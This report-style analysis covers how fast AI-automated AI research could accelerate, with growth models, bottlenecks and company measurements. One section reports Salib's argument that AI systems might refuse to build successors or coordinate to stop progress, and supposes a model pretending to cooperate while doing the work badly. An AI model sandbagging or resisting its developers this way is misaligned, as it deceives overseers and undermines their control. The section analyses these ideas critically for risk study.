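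A growth rate of A log A could describe a real process, such as one where A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. A growth equation has an asymptote if the times needed for each small increase in A, all the way to infinity, add up to a finite total. The total is infinite for A log A but finite for A^1.001, though the two curves might look similar for a very long stretch.

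Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that an asymptote is coming. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would have no asymptote.

Ord's more important correction is that better models arrive in steps, whereas the equations treat improvement as continuous. The generation time is the time between a model starting work and its successor starting work. If it is always six months, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at that date, however large the steps are. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but can never fall below some minimum, even a minute.

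An asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. In an example Ord takes from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, computers double in speed after two years, and the researchers designing them are programs running on those computers. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if successive generations took one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote.

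The size of the improvement in each generation hardly matters. Ord proves that if generation times shrink fast enough, A needs only to keep growing without an upper bound, so adding 1, then a half, then a third, and so on would be enough. No improvement is big enough to make up for generation times that don't shrink fast enough.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips may take decades. Ord therefore considers it plausible that growth in an explosion would start at its human-driven exponential rate, then accelerate as automation shortened the generation time. Once that time reached its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential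 and finally level off.

None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion, would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year. Chan and colleagues' result doesn't depend on an asymptote either, but it requires fast generations or very large steps. The ninth doubling in their series takes about two weeks, so if a successor still took months to make, each new model would have to bring several doublings at once.

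### Losses and delays in the loop

Burtsev's theory also includes a delay, along with the possibility that some improvements never reach the next model. The loop amplifies small improvements when

χa/σ > 1

The gain, a, is how much an increase in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing were wasted. χ (chi) is the fraction of this gain that reaches the successor, and σ (sigma) measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If nothing is lost and capability means the logarithm of A, the formula reduces to λ/β, so Burtsev's ratio equals r. But a laboratory with an r of 1.5 that failed to use 40 per cent of its potential gains would have a ratio of 0.9, and its loop would die down.

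The delay limits how fast the amplification can go, but does not affect whether the ratio is above or below 1. The effect of a small improvement cannot grow faster than the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the delay, however much research a company does each year. Burtsev's main simulations use a delay of six months. With that delay, the effect takes at least ten months to double if the ratio is 1.5, and more than three and a half years if it is 1.1.

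Burtsev also lets the difficulty rise as researchers approach the limits of their current methods, whereas Jones's formula with a constant β does not. The ratio then falls back below 1, and the episode ends. A new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another episode.

### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model, AI progress means that the same chips can run more AI researchers. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, and says that the intelligence explosion still lacks a proper model. Tadepalli illustrates the problem by arguing that the standard model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

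Ord suggests treating the model as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. This is reasonable if AI systems are already as good as people at research, but accounting for intelligence could raise or lower r. If intelligence matters much more than the number of researchers, r is higher than estimated. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, and using it as the measure of progress would lower r.

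There is also no agreed scale for intelligence, and whether AI is improving faster than exponentially can depend on the scale chosen. Ord gives the example of chess computers, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their odds of beating a given opponent have risen exponentially. Whether there is an asymptote depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

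Tadepalli tries to fix the model by separating efficiency from capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do. Both have to improve fast enough for the feedback loop to speed itself up. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

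Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The calculation also requires an assumption about how much research work consists of long tasks. In the main calculation, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency, but the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

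Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too rough and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. Efficiency had the weaker return in 80 per cent of the runs, which is the more dependable finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

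### Several loops at once

Better AI also earns money, which buys more chips, and AI can help design those chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek developed a general theory of such connected loops in a paper revised in July 2026. As Cunningham and colleagues explain it, the method starts with a grid of numbers showing how strongly each growing quantity, such as efficiency, data or training compute, speeds up the growth of every other. A single number calculated from the grid, its dominant eigenvalue, measures how strongly the whole system amplifies itself. Growth accelerates if that number is above 1.

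The software loop may therefore be part of a larger system that sustains itself, even if the loop is too weak to do so alone. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper also shows that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to explosive growth even if some tasks remain unautomated. The loops through chips and revenue are slower than the one through software.

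Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to companies where people still do part of the research. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. In their basic model, higher efficiency affects the speed of further progress through two loops, one direct, because it makes ideas harder or easier to find, and one through more capable AI. If the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, the strengths are 1−β and λ, so the condition is again that λ must be greater than β.

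The links in the feedback loop can weaken over time, so an acceleration may turn out to be only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute at all, overall efficiency would at most double. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance can at most double that performance.

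An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to get better at finding improved algorithms, where results are relatively easy to check by machine, but not at most of the work that the rest of the economy pays for. Algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while the effect outside the laboratory stayed much smaller.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how close AI research is to such a feedback loop, using an index from Epoch AI that rates models' capability on a single scale. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising.

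METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The most uncertain link is the central one, from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress. They write that none of the evidence for an early end to the acceleration is overwhelming, and that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the same calculation, think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

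## What could slow or stop the loop

Besides AI researchers, an automated laboratory needs chips to test ideas on, data to train on and time to finish each training run, and it may still need people for some of the work. Any of these needs could hold research back, however many AI researchers the laboratory ran. Diminishing returns are already part of r, but most estimates of r leave out these other needs.

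### Chips for experiments

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method works, so they test it on a model, which takes compute. If the supply of chips is fixed, extra AI researchers might just mean a longer wait to run experiments. Each discovery also takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find.

How much a shortage of compute would slow the loop depends on whether careful thought can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and compute limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are.

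Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calculates that maximum with a standard formula:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is the amount of thinking researchers do, and both equal 1 today. When the two are complements, ρ (rho) is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, research effort can therefore never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's level.

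| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | about 30 times |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0 | 1 | no maximum |

Most estimates of ρ from the wider economy fall within the table's range, and one for American manufacturing is about −0.4. Forethought doubts that they apply to AI research, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Forethought thinks a maximum below ten times is implausible and puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. At those values, a shortage of compute would have little effect until late in an explosion.

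Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI research itself. They used 27 yearly observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, so they could see how the companies responded.

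They fitted two models. In one, research effort depends on the raw amount of compute. This model gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee. Compute and researchers would then be good substitutes, and an explosion would only require r to be above 1.

In the other model, research effort depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that such an experiment now costs more relative to wages, even though each unit of compute is cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows. With any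 elasticity below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because if it were true, a fixed team of humans could have set off an explosion without AI.

In the frontier-experiments model, better algorithms do not let a company run more full-size experiments. Suppose a company has as much compute for research as for its main training run. It can do one experiment the size of the main run, or a thousand at a thousandth of the size. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for training, the company can do twice as many experiments of the old size. But it will also use the algorithm to train a main model that would previously have needed twice the compute, so it can still run only one experiment at that scale. It can get around this limit only if its researchers keep getting better at predicting the results of large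 experiments from small ones.

We cannot tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their estimate for the model that uses this number could be badly wrong. In an intermediate case, where the elasticity is exactly 1, progress has no maximum speed but the need for compute still weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill used this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* when they calculated that a need for experiments could cut r to a third.

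Forethought argues that near-frontier experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments that the world has enough chips to run has therefore fallen, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. But the total supply of compute grew throughout those years, and it would not grow during a software-driven explosion.

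Some past algorithmic progress probably depended on growth in training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that many improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs. Developers who kept scaling up gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while the gains for builders of smaller models were much closer to those from better hardware. Forethought accepted in a later article that this could prevent an intelligence explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the true r is half of what researchers have estimated, which would put both Tadepalli's 1.07 and Ho and Whitfill's average of about 1.4 below 1.

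An improvement of this kind may also look modest in a small test, which makes it hard to find without running large ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance extends to very small models, but only if researchers tune them fully. Such experiments already help with model design, but they are less useful for research on training data and can predict large-scale results only to a limited extent.

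However, compute is not always what limits AI agents' research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research projects with OpenAI's agent Codex on more powerful chips. Codex's papers scored slightly lower in automated review than before (4.26 against 4.51), which suggests that poor experimental design was the limit. A shortage of chips might matter more once agents design better experiments.

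Allowing for this uncertainty, Forethought roughly estimated in a 2025 note that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software gains alone could achieve, in under a year, what would otherwise take 100,000 times as much training compute.

### Work that only people can do

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a computer can finish a job if only part of the job can be speeded up. The same formula applies to research:

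overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and S is how many times faster it gets. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the work (f = 0.9) ten times as fast (S = 10). That part now takes 9 per cent of the original time and the rest still takes 10 per cent, so the whole job takes 19 per cent as long and is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the rest would still take 10 per cent of the original time, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 10. In an example from *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025), doing 40 per cent of a job 90 times as fast makes the whole job only about 65 per cent faster.

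Human code review could slow the loop. Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company has already automated part of the checking by having a Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which engineers had missed.

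The main reply to Amdahl's argument is that the human share of the work keeps shrinking. If each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the remaining human work, which is Tadepalli's figure, a human share of 10 per cent would fall to 1.6 per cent after two doublings, and the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to about 60 times. The human share never reaches zero in Tadepalli's model, but research could still accelerate if the share shrinks fast enough.

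Tadepalli assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for slow progress on others, which Amdahl's formula doesn't allow. Without this assumption, Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns for capability would drop from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above 1. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs, capability improved fast enough in 85 per cent of the runs.

But this reply assumes that task length is a good measure of difficulty. A research director might choose next year's projects in an afternoon and not find out for a year whether the choice was right. If AI stayed bad at a few short but essential decisions, they would remain bottlenecks even if it could handle longer tasks. Chan and colleagues say there is no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

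Research could still become much faster even if humans always had to do part of it. Anthropic estimates that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of the total work. If that share were 5 per cent and AI never learned to do it, research could become up to 20 times as fast.

Amdahl's formula also assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law (1988), which assumes that people with faster computers take on bigger problems. Anthropic's staff have used Claude this way, for work they would not otherwise have done, such as long-postponed repairs. The extra work makes a laboratory more productive, but it speeds up the loop only if it leads to better models.

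### Long training runs

Chan and colleagues note that training a frontier model can take three months or more, and nobody can use a successor until its training is finished. Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop when runs reach around nine months, probably by about 2027, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a company eventually does better to start later than to train for longer. By the same reasoning, faster progress in algorithms would favour shorter runs.

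Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow such an explosion. A company can use a gain in efficiency to train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in less time. Suppose that, ignoring retraining, efficiency must double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but still happens. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, so needing one more would make acceleration take nearly 40 per cent longer.

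This estimate of the delay from retraining assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, and that they can split the training across enough chips to do so. The delay would be longer if full automation came suddenly, while runs still took 100 days. In one of Forethought's simple simulations, the equations reach their asymptote after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the first run takes 30 days.

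Developers can avoid some of the delay by improving a model they already have. They can train it further, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, then use it in research almost at once. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far this can go. Ord's proof rules out an asymptote if generation times can't shrink towards zero, but progress could still accelerate greatly before generation times reach their minimum.

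### How many researchers can work at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI reaches expert level and costs no more to run than today's models. But that many researchers might duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can use the second set of inputs the same way as the first. Research is different because two teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one team would.

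The exponent λ in Jones's equation allows for duplicated effort, but the equation still implies that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce becomes. Trammell argues instead that research has a maximum speed at any given time. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up their work and learn from one another's results.

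Better tools can raise the maximum. Trammell calls them parallelization technology and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual equations still hold. If they fall behind the workforce but still improve faster than technology in general, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

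Researchers have barely studied which of these is likely. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share their code and results. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that one Einstein and one Bohr advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have.

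### Data and feedback

A shortage of data affects some fields much more than others. Models can learn mathematics, programming and much of AI research from their own attempts, because a program can check the results. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where feedback may be slower, less reliable and more expensive. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives driving as another example. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly they can learn by trial and error.

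Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Forethought's article on data argues that this wouldn't stop a software-driven explosion, because better software can reach the same capability with less data and compute. It argues that the quality of the data and the subjects the data covers are more serious problems.

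A lack of training data could slow the loop. Developers can now pay experts to demonstrate how they work, but no expert can demonstrate research that is better than any human's, so AI systems would have to produce those examples themselves. AI systems would also invent techniques that nobody had written about. Current models learned about transformers from millions of articles, tutorials and programs as well as the original paper. An architecture invented by AI would have no such literature, so models might use it less well than the one it was meant to replace.

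Forethought expects these problems to slow the explosion without preventing it. If each generation takes less time to build than the last, that remains true when they all take 50 per cent longer. This argument holds as long as the percentage stays the same. If each new technique were harder to teach to a model than the one before, the percentage would rise, and the growing delay could cancel the acceleration.

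The sceptics in Transformer's article think data would be a problem earlier. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, argues that AI research depends on skills that nobody has written down, including producing chips and running huge computing clusters. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, Reed would expect recording to take months before training could begin, and the first attempt to fail. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training tasks for frontier developers. Some of these tasks teach models to resist malicious instructions, and building them takes experts in attacking AI systems, who are very scarce.

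Forethought agrees that a lack of data could plausibly delay the automation of AI research. It disagrees with the sceptics mainly about what happens afterwards, when automated researchers could work on ways to learn from less data.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably have good reasons not to. Salib writes that such systems would "fear" their successors, but the argument requires only that they act as if they did.

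Salib starts from a common argument for why advanced AI could threaten people. A very capable system could have almost any goal, and nearly any goal is easier to achieve by staying in operation and gaining resources. It is also hard to give a system exactly the goals one intends. Salib's first claim is that an AI that builds a better AI faces the same threat. In one example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware that the old one runs on. Giving the successor a copy of the original goal might not help, because if each AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself, the two are competitors.

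Salib's second claim is that an AI would probably understand this danger before it knew how to prevent it. Humans can already see the risk of building a misaligned AI, but even experts still find alignment difficult. A roughly human-level AI would therefore have reason to wait until it could align a successor with its own goals. If it learned how to do that first, it could improve itself without this risk.

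The third claim is that AI systems could stop one another from going ahead. Competition may explain why humans keep building more capable AI despite the risks, and AI systems might face the same pressure. But Salib cites game theory research suggesting that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people do. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

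Even if models objected to building their successors, that might not stop the loop, because companies decide whether to build a successor and can train models to do the work. A model trained to solve research problems could be very good at them without having any long-term goal that a successor would threaten. Agents already build models when people ask them to, as Conitzer's small experiment showed. If a model refused, its developer could train it further or use a different one.

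A model could also pretend to cooperate and do the work badly. That might slow the loop, but the model would be deliberately deceiving its developer. Salib's argument also wouldn't protect people from an AI that had learned to align successors with its own goals, because the AI would have no reason left to avoid building them, even if those goals were harmful to humans.

### Preventing acceleration or only limiting it

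Limited compute is the factor most likely to prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. It would do so if useful experiments had to grow in step with frontier training runs, or if enough of the past progress in algorithms depended on growing compute. If compute and researchers are only mildly complementary, progress could still accelerate for a while, reach a maximum speed, and then slow down as ideas got harder to find.

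Tasks that AI never learned to do would also set an upper limit, though it might be very high. Limits on parallel work could keep research from continuing to accelerate, but even in Trammell's worst case it might still become faster than it is now. Long training runs and a shortage of data would probably only delay the loop, provided the delays don't grow from one generation to the next. Salib's argument gives little reason to expect the loop to stop while companies control the training.

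Software must also reach physical limits eventually. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion after AI research is fully automated. At the recent pace of progress, gains of that size would take 6 to 16 years.

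## How much of AI research AI systems do today

How much these limits matter depends on how far automation has gone. A company can measure the share of its work that agents do, estimate how much faster its employees work, or track how quickly its models improve. These measures give very different results, even within one company. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Staff guessed in March that AI made them four times as productive, and in October that it made them twelve times as fast. Its models were improving about twice as fast as before.

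### What the companies count

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. That figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary code-generating programs. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The eightfold rise in code per engineer is weaker evidence. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

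Writing code under an engineer's direction is also different from carrying out a piece of research. Anthropic published a figure in September 2026 that comes closer to measuring research. Chan and colleagues report that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. The figure depends on how the company divides research into pieces and what it counts as high-level supervision. Agents also tend to take over the easier pieces first, so the work they completed may account for less than 26 per cent of the total difficulty.

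If the 26 per cent were a share of working time, and agents did all of that work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 worth. The ratio doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of OpenAI's research, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or do in one hour what would take a person a week.

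OpenAI also found that experiments per active experimenter were higher in August than at any time since its records began in January 2025. Use of its coding agent, Codex, rose as well, but the company's compute had also grown a lot, and more compute allows more experiments with or without agents.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of more than sixty AI R&D tasks that Epoch AI had compiled. The list covers deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the training, analysing results and communicating them. Output grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output. The amount of text understates the importance of planning, since a decision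 to drop a project takes a sentence and the code for a new one may take thousands of lines. OpenAI says, however, that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that agents have taken over some work that used to interrupt skilled people.

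### How well agents carry out specified tasks

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

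A real training run is unlikely to become 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and developers have already optimised the code for their largest runs. Comparing Claude with earlier models and with a person is more informative, because they all started from the same code. On a task with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score, Claude went from slightly worse than a skilled person to far better in less than a year.

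Other tests show similar progress. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. On METR's measure of time horizon, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, while Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

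Anthropic measures Claude's performance on everyday work, which is messier than a benchmark, by tracking how often it completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. The work would normally have taken two or three days.

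However, another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and the mix of tasks changes over time. "Open-ended" is also used narrowly here. Nobody told Claude how to find the fault, but everyone knew that success meant the jobs would stop crashing.

In OpenAI's figures, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 among tasks whose outcome the company could determine. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work still saves a person most of that time, but only if someone notices the mistake. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

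### How much faster people work

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions.

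The October figure is even less rigorous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. On average, they estimated that Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work roughly twelvefold.

A controlled experiment would be better, and METR has tried to run one, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR's first study found that experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI, but the data came from February to June 2025, and the tools have improved greatly since. METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse,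 which would make AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. When a developer ran several agents at once, nobody could reliably tell how long each task had taken.

Even a perfect measurement of how fast individual researchers work would not show how fast AI research is advancing. By Amdahl's law, if people did 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, the overall pace would only double. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training run. Anthropic has also found that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

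### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR examined the pace of progress more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

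METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores stop rising. The index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the scores together, so models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. Using Anthropic's version of the index, AECI, METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October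 2025 as before.

The 95 per cent interval around that figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR also tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. These gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. This illustrates Ord's point that acceleration can depend on the scale. If a one-point gain near the top of the index takes more ability than one lower down, the index understates recent progress. If it takes less, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale itself.

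Adding models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would be a reason to distrust the 1.9 estimate. Anthropic also seems to have had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster by comparison.

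Evidence from unreleased models, however, makes a lasting acceleration more likely. METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, which let it include some that the public has never used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the result with an earlier estimate of about 1.7 that lacked the most recent internal models. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

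METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. For October 2026, METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. If the pace had doubled, the extra help from AI would have added about 80 per cent of the old pace. If the pace had risen to only 1.3 times, it would have added about a quarter. Claude Code came out in the middle of the comparison period, so AI was already contributing to research then, and its total contribution was larger than its contribution to the acceleration.

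The 80 per cent figure is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also did not test the unreleased models itself.

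There are some reasons to trust METR's conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer of AI development, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's own estimates were also close to METR's. In August, the company's public report said the speed-up was significant but less than twofold. A private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from that version's numbers that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

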